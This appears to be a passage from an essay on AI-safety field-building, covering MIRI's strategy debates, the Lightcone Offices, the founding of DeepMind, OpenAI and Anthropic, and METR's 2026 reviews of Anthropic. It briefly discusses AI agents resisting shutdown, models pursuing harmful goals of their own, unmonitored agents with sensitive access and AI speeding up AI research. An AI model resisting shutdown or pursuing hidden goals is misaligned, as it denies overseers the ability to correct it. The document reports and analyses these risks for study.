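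Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He wanted a decentralised field of brilliant academics, like string theory. Yudkowsky found this attractive but couldn't imagine how everyone could learn to build a safe AI without someone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. MIRI was already trying to engage academics, so Muehlhauser thought the more substantial disagreement was over whether most of the work could safely happen in public, which MIRI doubted.

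#### Self-criticism

Yudkowsky said that people who invent schemes for Friendly AI almost never ask how those schemes could fail. In computer security, by contrast, everyone learns to attack their own designs. He recalled that when he started out, he went through about ten ideas of his own, rejected each, and ended up with one that was still bad.

Karnofsky thought a simpler explanation was that these people hadn't taken the subject seriously. He said that in many new fields, casual visitors say stupid things until the field gains some credibility. He added that a field can be self-critical even if its members aren't. Steinhardt offered himself as an example, since his adviser kept telling him off for not criticising his own ideas enough.

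Amodei objected that the argument was circular because Yudkowsky's evidence that others lacked the skill came entirely from Friendly AI, a subject whose importance was in dispute. Amodei asked for an example from any other field in which Yudkowsky had the skill and others didn't, but Yudkowsky didn't give one. Steinhardt went further, saying that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky replied that he could understand how it looked that way from the outside.

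A founder who judges newcomers by their first ideas about the founder's own subject may mistake familiarity or agreement for truth-seeking. Steinhardt suggested ignoring people's specific proposals for at least their first hundred hours and judging their more general skills instead. Later in the meeting, Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He said he hadn't been especially self-critical, but had expected the problem to be very hard and so assumed his early ideas were wrong. Expecting a problem to be hard is much easier to teach than a rare disposition, which weakens the case for searching for people who already have that disposition.

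#### Willingness to switch causes

Karnofsky thought academics lacked only one important quality, cause neutrality, which is the willingness to choose problems by how much good solving them would do. He said academics work brilliantly on a problem once they have picked it, but pick it somewhat randomly. He thought the field would have plenty of good researchers if it could interest them for any reason besides the good it would do. Yudkowsky thought academics lacked about six qualities, including cause neutrality, but had trouble naming the others. Karnofsky admitted that neither view could be tested at the time.

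Their disagreement matters for Bostrom's trade. If Karnofsky was right, a field can use good problems, money and status to recruit people who don't care much about safety, and still get good safety research. It would need committed people mainly to choose the problems and decide what to do with the answers.

#### Rallying people to safety

According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei pointed out that NASA takes asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. Yudkowsky answered that governments could more or less understand biotechnology but not AI. His pessimism about academics came partly from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that he said had tried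 and failed to engage them. Amodei thought Foresight had simply been wrong about the technology.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky's institute reported that it had been too pessimistic about how receptive the public and policymakers would be in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a halt was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking participants for their probability of doom. These examples show interest, but not yet the useful action that Karnofsky and Amodei had predicted.

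#### How finished a problem must be

The fourth dispute was about how to involve outsiders. Amodei thought it was enough to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, because academics are trained to do the rest. Yudkowsky thought he would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before he could hand it to anyone. Steinhardt agreed with Amodei in principle but accepted that more people would take on nearly finished problems, since these are easy to turn into a paper.

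They then tried it with a real problem. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself, but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that always halts when a particular input changes to 1. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with goals would build itself a new machine without that feature. After several more attempts, Steinhardt understood what Yudkowsky wanted but thought other problems had to come first. As Yudkowsky expected, plain English was not enough at first, but Steinhardt, an able graduate student, needed only part of an afternoon to catch up.

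Later events supported the critics on this point. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper that Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote, describes its problems mostly in ordinary prose, and many machine-learning researchers did join the field. But MIRI now thinks the field mostly works on questions that avoid the real difficulties, so in its view Yudkowsky's doubts about outsiders were justified. The two sides never agreed on what would count as progress, so the growth of the field couldn't settle their argument.

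In *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky's essays were good at persuading people and had attracted many readers to LessWrong, but that sceptical, highly capable people don't necessarily want to be persuaded. The essays that built the community may therefore have put off some of the truth-seekers MIRI most wanted for research.

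### From research to policy

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI cut outreach further and left most of it to university groups and other organisations. In 2017 MIRI moved from mathematical foundations to more engineering-heavy research, much of which it kept private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and communications its priority.

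MIRI gave two main reasons. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public's reaction to its warnings had made an international halt seem more achievable. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that solid technical arguments aimed at regulators and company leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

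A reader regretted the change for another reason, worrying that MIRI was treating the failure of its own approach as evidence that every approach would fail. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the technical problem, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and progress seemed impossible until someone questioned that assumption. If the reader was right, the close-knit group that Yudkowsky's essays helped to create was too uniform to explore the problem well.

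If MIRI's later research achieved little, then by its own standards it probably lost little by building a community first. An earlier start on research could still have been useful, because MIRI would have found out sooner that its approach didn't work and might have attracted people with other ideas.

MIRI has also been unusually willing to abandon its plans, as Bostrom hoped a safety-minded developer would be. It gave up its founding goal within about three years and later publicly admitted that its main research programme had failed. But it had no product to protect, and its leaders still believed in the danger after each change, so we can infer less about how they would respond to evidence against that belief.

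### The Lightcone Offices

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) contains messages that Lightcone's Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace wrote to the office's users. The office opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and related subjects, and closed on 24 March 2023. Between 500 and 600 people used it, including guests and people who came only for parties. Three organisations had their main office there, and MATS participants worked there too.

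Rent was about $70,000 a month, roughly 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone wanted to start quickly and stay flexible. Food and drink came to another $35,000. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), an EA Forum discussion, Habryka put the total at closer to $3 million because Lightcone had rented a second floor for five or six months. That is about $5,500 for each person who ever used the office, or just under $30,000 for each of the hundred or so who had more or less permanent access. The office also took up a great deal of the Lightcone staff's attention. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there just to notice how the culture was changing.

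The investment made sense only if the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. Habryka had doubted this for some time. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his foundation had helped fund Lightcone. Habryka thought FTX was unusual in scale but not very unusual in its attitude to honesty. He had written down most of his other doubts the month before the collapse, so they weren't just a reaction to it.

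#### Careerism and weaker truth-seeking

Pace thought many newcomers had come for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about research or trying to work out how the community gave out rewards, because both kinds asked the same questions. Another had joined a project to find the next Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they were looking for, this person knew little about him and was repeating a colleague's phrase.

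Habryka saw truth-seeking decline as people felt less able to speak openly. Influential people had privately asked him to delete or discourage LessWrong posts on subjects such as OpenAI's lack of seriousness about alignment, without first arguing against the posts in public. Many researchers told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley. He blamed a high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy, in which people had to adopt certain views to seem to have good judgement. He also thought many alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate.

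#### Growth that might do harm

Both men worried about where the community's people and money ended up. Pace listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that drew on its resources but weren't built on his values. Habryka believed that people worried about AI had done a very substantial share of the work of building it, and that learning about the danger had made many of them race faster. On that view, an office that makes everyone more productive also speeds up the harm. He thought this likely enough that he couldn't justify growing the community "pretty indiscriminately".

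Lightcone's admission policy had made the problem worse. Lightcone gave office places to people whose work the team respected, but also to anyone in good standing in the wider community, such as people with a large grant or widely read research. Over the last year, Pace had based his decisions mainly on good standing. He expected that Bankman-Fried would have got a place if the office had existed five years earlier and he had asked for one. Habryka also kept out some interesting but slightly awkward people under social pressure, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake.

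The office selected people largely by reputation and not by commitment, so it was a poor test of Bostrom's advice. Pace said he would rather have spent four days with a larger group at a workshop and then invested in the best few. When a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked why Lightcone hadn't simply chosen its users more carefully, Habryka answered that it was trying to support the whole community and couldn't decide on its own who belonged.

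### Replies and doubts

Habryka suspected that his account came partly from feeling alienated as his social circle became more professional, and noted that people in this position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. He also felt threatened by the growing demand for machine-learning skills. He didn't know whether the people who said they thought better outside Berkeley had produced better work. Pace became more hopeful after interviewing 16 people who used the office, because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

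One commenter guessed that only 10% to 20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka wanted to put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. Rohin Shah, who worked there, agreed that a good part of his own work belonged in it and defended that part as worth doing. But he thought it "pretty wild" to include the rest. Another commenter suspected that the two sides were counting different people, since the share depends on whether "the field" includes Anthropic's capability researchers or everyone who once received a safety grant.

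A MATS participant who had spent a summer in the office reported learning more than three times as fast there as when working without other alignment researchers nearby. If that is accurate, ten weeks in the office, which cost Lightcone roughly $4,000, were worth about thirty weeks elsewhere. That would be excellent value, but Habryka's objection was about what people went on to do with the skills.

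Someone who had worked in the office from early on recommended choosing people who want to understand agents over people who want to reduce existential risk. An interest in agents may well be harder to fake than concern about risk. Another commenter strongly disagreed, because this would tie the field to one research approach.

Commenters also asked how much the community had sped up AI. One guessed five years in expectation. Habryka thought the effect was large but gave only about a 3% chance that it exceeded a decade, since computing power would by then have become cheap enough for someone else to try the same methods. Even a fraction of five years is far more than the few weeks in most estimates for human-feedback research, mainly because the guesses about the community include the founding of companies. A more optimistic commenter, who had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe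 from 80% to between 1% and 10%, thought the community's overall influence had been strongly positive.

Pace contrasted projects he distrusted with MIRI, CFAR and Bostrom's institute, which he thought had the right values. A critic on the EA Forum, who disclosed old ties to effective altruism at Oxford, used Habryka and Pace's own argument to challenge this contrast. If the community's main effect was to speed up AI, the critic argued, those three organisations had a large share of the responsibility because they had spread the ideas. This is a serious objection to the view that careerists spoiled a good community, because the ideas of its most committed founders may have done more harm than the people who came later for the jobs.

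### Founder effects without a comparison group

The two histories aren't independent evidence. Lightcone runs the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and when it closed the office, its finances were still part of those of CFAR, which had taken over MIRI's rationality training. Tallinn, who first heard about the problem from MIRI, paid for Lightcone's hotel. These links show that a small group's early choices can affect where people meet, who pays and which ideas they discuss more than fifteen years later. They also show that good founding norms have to be actively maintained. Habryka controlled the community's main forum and one of its main offices and cared a great deal about open discussion, but he still turned away people he wanted to admit.

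The histories can't show how much of this the founders caused. AI became famous and lucrative between 2013 and 2023, and a field with very different founders would also have attracted people who wanted well-paid jobs. The histories also don't show what would have happened if MIRI had published mathematics from 2006. It might have had a smaller community with better academic connections, or attracted nobody and closed. Most of the evidence about how the culture changed comes from two people who helped build it, and they had no measurements from before the change.

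Lightcone knew who had keycards, so someone could find out what those people do now and compare those who joined the community before it had much money with those who joined later. Lightcone has not published such a comparison. Its next venue, Lighthaven, is in the hotel that Tallinn's loan paid for. Lighthaven charges for most things, which Habryka says makes people less sycophantic. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents instead of more than a hundred people with regular access, chooses them more carefully, and hosts large events for neighbouring communities. Habryka is much happier with it, but Lightcone changed the price, the size and the selection all at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

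## AI companies founded by people worried about AI risk

MIRI and Lightcone gathered people first and hoped that good technical work would follow. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic instead set out to build the most capable AI they could, expecting that whoever was ahead would attract the best researchers and have the most say over how the technology turned out. Some founders of each company took the danger seriously from the start, and each company drew people, ideas or money from the community that MIRI had helped to create.

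### DeepMind

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2009 blog post about funding safe AI, he wrote that MIRI seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated effort to design a provably correct system. He thought betting on one "highly constrained horse" would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that worked like a venture-capital fund, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, while general ideas about safety developed in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible.

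Legg took the danger seriously. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009, which ended with a slide about what might go wrong by the early 2020s. Legg's plan left most of the safety work until researchers had a real design to study, as Bostrom and Amodei would recommend much later. The leading team would therefore have to be able to stop for as long as that work took. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said that close to superintelligence it might be best to pause the push for performance and examine the system in minute detail. He wanted the world's greatest minds to join in then, and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

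Few AI developers thought this way at the time. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in DeepMind, told Karnofsky that the developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn). So a company whose founders had thought about it for years appealed to people who worried about AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took general-purpose AI seriously. He added that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic of his company and may have exaggerated.

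DeepMind lost full control of its pace when Google bought it in 2014. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete on products. Hassabis still leads the combined laboratory, but for the kind of pause he described, he would now need the consent of a parent company with several rivals close behind.

### OpenAI

In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that became public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's founding announcement that December warned of the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Google's DeepMind had hoped to gather the best people in one careful project, but it gave OpenAI's founders a reason to start a competing one.

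Recruiting was an explicit part of OpenAI's strategy. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Musk in early 2016 that sharing everything was the right policy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affected society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first.

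In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, by giving it influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years earlier, Amodei and Karnofsky had urged MIRI to trust ordinary researchers with AI safety, and they were now following that advice at a company where safety researchers worked alongside everyone else.

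#### How safety research led to GPT-3

In her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that one of Amodei's teams had been teaching simple game-playing agents from human feedback and wanted to try the method on a system that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. The first GPT model was too weak for this, so Amodei's researchers joined Alec Radford, who had built it, and trained larger and larger versions, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

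Amodei then wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. According to Hao, Amodei answered that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so it would have time to make the model safe before less careful developers caught up.

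The lead didn't last, partly because OpenAI published its methods and sold access to the model. Ideas also spread through a safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 with a memo on the benefits of scaling language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. OpenAI's language models also helped bring in money. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout against Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI until researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019.

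This was the deliberate speed-up that, as section 4 explained, an average over ordinary safety papers can hide.

### Anthropic

At the end of 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. It said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a new project, which they expected to focus less on products and more on research. Amodei later said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. Most of its founding team had written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which shows how a language model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters.

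The safety community supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, invested in the first funding round. About a year later, Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX in shares without voting rights. This was by far the largest investment at that stage. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company was making sure it had the culture and governance to develop AI responsibly as it grew.

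In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic gave several reasons for working at the frontier. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study them. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. And a company at the frontier has more influence on policy and on what rivals accept as normal practice. Anthropic's leaders often call the effect they hope to have on rivals a "race to the top". The company acknowledged that working at the frontier could speed up AI development.

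The strategy has worked very well for recruiting. A commentator quoted in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, a collection of web clippings, argues that OpenAI lost "huge amounts of talent to Anthropic in particular". He thinks Anthropic offers researchers the chance to build something godlike while being known for caring about the danger. He gives no figures. Most available figures come from investors who count job changes on online profiles. These counts can suggest where people went, but not whether they moved because of safety.

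Some recruits came from the organisations that were supposed to watch the companies. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been at Open Philanthropy since 2019, moved there to help design the character of its AI model, Claude (Carlsmith, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Such moves give careful people influence over the most capable systems, but they leave fewer careful outsiders who have nothing to lose by criticising the companies.

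### Whether the commitment lasted

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board had explained its decision badly and had not named safety as the reason, so the staff's choice is weak evidence of how much they cared about safety. But the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was one of OpenAI's main safeguards, and the people the company had recruited made that power unusable.

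In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new team on aligning superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project.

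Kokotajlo showed his commitment in a way that an interview can't test. Departures like his show that researchers can stay committed to safety after they lose faith in their employer, but they also reduce the share of committed researchers at the company. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers are committed to safety and 20 of those leave in protest, the committed share falls from 30% to 12.5%. When the people who leave start or join a new competitor, as happened in 2021, they also add another company to the race. Bostrom's founder effect depends on committed people staying and influencing those who arrive later.

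#### Resignation at Anthropic

Anthropic had largely avoided such public resignations until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon believed neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

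Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly agreed with parts of this while staying in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees are the most concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

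If Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are right, there is a real founder effect at Anthropic, where the founders' beliefs have survived much better than at OpenAI and people can state them in public without resigning. But the belief that AI is very dangerous has become a reason to go faster, since it makes losing to a careless rival seem worse. Bostrom wanted developers who would reliably scrap a promising design for a safer one, which is very hard for anyone who thinks that stopping would leave the future to somebody worse. Two months after Coxon left, Anthropic did delay a training run, but only by six weeks.

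Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that after Coxon resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders cited them while promising a bill to pause AI development. An outsider who wrote the same words would probably have reached far fewer people. Placing safety-minded people in AI companies may therefore be valuable partly because the few who leave can draw more attention than outsiders.

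#### Changed plans and broken promises

Critics accuse Anthropic's leaders of quietly abandoning safety commitments. A reader of one such critique thought it was written more to lower trust in the company than to find out what was going on, and pointed out that leaders sometimes need to change their minds. Outsiders have trouble telling a real change of mind from an abandoned commitment, because a truth-seeking company should revise its promises when it learns something, and a company under commercial pressure will claim to be doing the same. One test is whether the revisions all favour profit. An essay on incentives in AI research described it as striking that several companies founded for safety had moved towards capability research, while none founded for capabilities had moved towards safety.

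### Safety staff inside the companies

The case against taking a safety job at a frontier company goes beyond spillover. Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that researchers can't keep up with the growing complexity of the systems their colleagues build, that employers can reassign them to commercial work, and that long hours among well-paid colleagues distort their judgement. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic people for capability research, lobby politicians and reassure customers. If so, a more sincere and impressive safety team helps the company grow more.

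Ellen directed much of the criticism at 80,000 Hours, which listed jobs at these companies, including some outside safety, as good ways to work on the world's most pressing problems. Ellen thought many applicants would click through without reading the organisation's longer warnings, and suggested linking to them above the button for each job. 80,000 Hours had removed one listing after an earlier complaint. A staff member disagreed with Ellen's overall view and replied that even a non-safety role at a frontier company could be the best step for some readers.

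Another person replied that the companies would fill these jobs with someone else anyway, an argument much like the case against withdrawing in section 4. This person thought even capability jobs were probably worth taking, because capability researchers see more of what the company is building and colleagues can't dismiss their worries as part of a safety researcher's job.

The argument that anyone who refuses a job will simply be replaced is plausible for an ordinary engineer in 2024, but not for the people who decided to train GPT-3. It also leaves out Ellen's proposal, which was for organisations such as 80,000 Hours to jointly stop endorsing the companies, so that a whole community would withdraw its labour and approval. A community that supplies a large share of the people who understand alignment might not be as easy to replace as one person who refuses a job.

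Ellen also asked why nobody had blown the whistle. The answer was that AI wasn't yet dangerous enough, and that people would give up jobs and fortunes when it was. Some have since done so, including Kokotajlo and Coxon. Most of their colleagues have stayed, including some who agree with them about the danger.

### Whether founding the companies made field-building harmful

The strongest objection to field-building, from section 2, is that it has probably done net harm so far if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count among its results.

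This argument holds only if AI would have arrived much later without the three companies. Hao's reporting gives some support for that. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind GPT, but its leaders declined to combine the company's scattered language projects into one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for resources after GPT-3 and didn't get them. Chinese companies treated large models as one direction among many, and a Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there could have raised $1 billion without saying exactly what it would build. A critic of Anthropic's founders guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

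The estimate of a few years is a guess about one product, and cheaper computing power would have made the same experiment easier each year. It is also unclear whether investors who worried about AI made the difference. Tallinn has said that Anthropic's founders could have raised just as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, but didn't want the profit motive to dominate the early strategy. He thought safety-minded investors might have helped with early recruiting but wasn't sure. He accepted that investing signalled approval, which had made him hesitate, but said the world would not obviously be better if he had declined. He spends the proceeds on AI safety, so the field has benefited from his decision and he has a stake in that conclusion.

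#### Habryka's and Bergal's replies

Even counting the companies, Habryka found it plausible but not obvious that field-building had done net harm. Like Bergal in section 2, he argued that whoever counts the companies must also count the movement's benefits. These included a public record of having worried about the problem for a long time and for altruistic reasons, and a body of thought that people now draw on to decide what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. His reply depends on the assumption that without the movement, nobody else would have built up an equally useful understanding in time.

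Bergal went further. She didn't think the companies had sped up AI enough for a slower world to have gained much time for useful preparation. In her view, that world would face the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". It may seem odd that a later arrival could leave less time. But preparation starts only when people begin to take the danger seriously, so

time to prepare = year AI arrives − year serious preparation starts

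Suppose, with invented dates, that the movement started preparation in 2014 and advanced AI arrives in 2030. Without the movement, AI would have arrived in 2036, but preparation would have started only in 2024. The movement brought AI six years closer but still gave people four more years to prepare, 16 instead of 12. If others would have noticed the danger by 2018 anyway, people would have had 18 years to prepare without the movement, so the movement would have done harm.

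Bergal's reply therefore depends on how late the alarm would have come without the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, began to warn the public in 2023 after seeing what language models could do. This suggests that capable systems would have caused some concern even without it, though only after they existed. The formula also favours the movement too much because it counts all years equally. A handful of people writing essays in 2014 did less to prepare than thousands working with capable models could do in 2034.

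Habryka's rule works for judging the movement as a whole, but a funder making a new decision can pay for research and warnings and refuse to help found another frontier company. Founders can still use those warnings without the approval of the people who wrote them. Telling ambitious people that a technology could decide humanity's future will make some of them want to build it first. Legg knew MIRI's position well when he rejected it, and Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping to inspire OpenAI, which Yudkowsky later wanted to shut down.

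#### The people who think for themselves

In another online debate, one side shared Bergal's view that future recruits will speed up AI much less than early ones did. Its reason was that people concerned about safety are no longer a large share of those who take general-purpose AI seriously.

The reply raises a problem for Bostrom's proposal. This participant said that many researchers now talk about general-purpose AI because it has become respectable, and that such people rarely see what comes next. In the participant's view, those who try to think for themselves about advanced AI set out the path that others follow, and often follow it themselves. The participant thought that Anthropic had caught up from far behind partly because its staff took self-improving AI more seriously than people at OpenAI or DeepMind did. If this is right, recruiting for truth-seeking can also select the people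 most able to accelerate AI, and an offset ratio based on typical researchers will not account for this. The participant gave no data, but the history of GPT-3 fits the claim.

#### Being first

The founders could accept that they had sped up AI and still defend the decision, because it also matters who builds the most capable systems. One essayist, using made-up dates, asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. A careful company's influence depends heavily on whether it is ahead when the dangerous systems arrive.

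Suppose that each year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a new company makes AI arrive four years sooner, adding 8 points of risk. If being first would let the company lower the risk by 15 points, founding it is worthwhile only if its chance of being first is above 8/15, or about 53%. Three companies can't all have a better than even chance of being first. They can all do good only if they speed up AI very little or make their rivals more careful even when they lose. This is why so much of Anthropic's case depends on the race to the top.

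### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

By late 2026, outsiders could check some of this against the company's own evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published reviews of Anthropic in October and November. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on alignment at OpenAI, so METR belongs to the same community as the people it examines. The community has produced an auditor as well as the companies, which supports Habryka's argument, but these ties make METR less independent than an auditor should ideally be.

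The October review concerned a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about whether its models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low as of July, though they called this a best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

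This is bad news for the founders' plan. They argued that safety researchers needed frontier models to learn how to make them safe. Five years later, the main reason for thinking those models safe was that they weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and Anthropic's other work was removing that reason. METR's review was fairly light, however, and METR saw only the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. The risk report also includes several embarrassing disclosures, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. One was a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

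#### How fast the models are improving

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

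The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. Well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The redactions may well be good for safety, but they also protect Anthropic's lead, and they mean the public has to trust METR's judgement.

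Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to account for the whole speedup. For overall progress to double, methods must advance three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds.

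Testing new methods also takes computing power. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, and tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates four to nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra doubts that the company could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

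Under its safety policy, Anthropic reaches a threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

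The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate but left out the doubt, which a truth-seeking reader most needed to know about. But the public knows about the gap because Anthropic let METR see the private version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence. He was surprised that METR's staff had not expected such acceleration, since people inside the companies had been openly warning about it.

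METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. That acceleration affects how much safety-minded employees can still achieve. While people direct the research, a resignation hurts a company more than it used to, because the company also loses what that researcher would have done with AI. Once AI systems can direct the research, the company no longer needs those employees, so they can't influence it by threatening to leave. Anyone who joined a frontier company to have influence at the critical moment may therefore need to use it before it is obvious that the moment has come.

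## Head counts and career records

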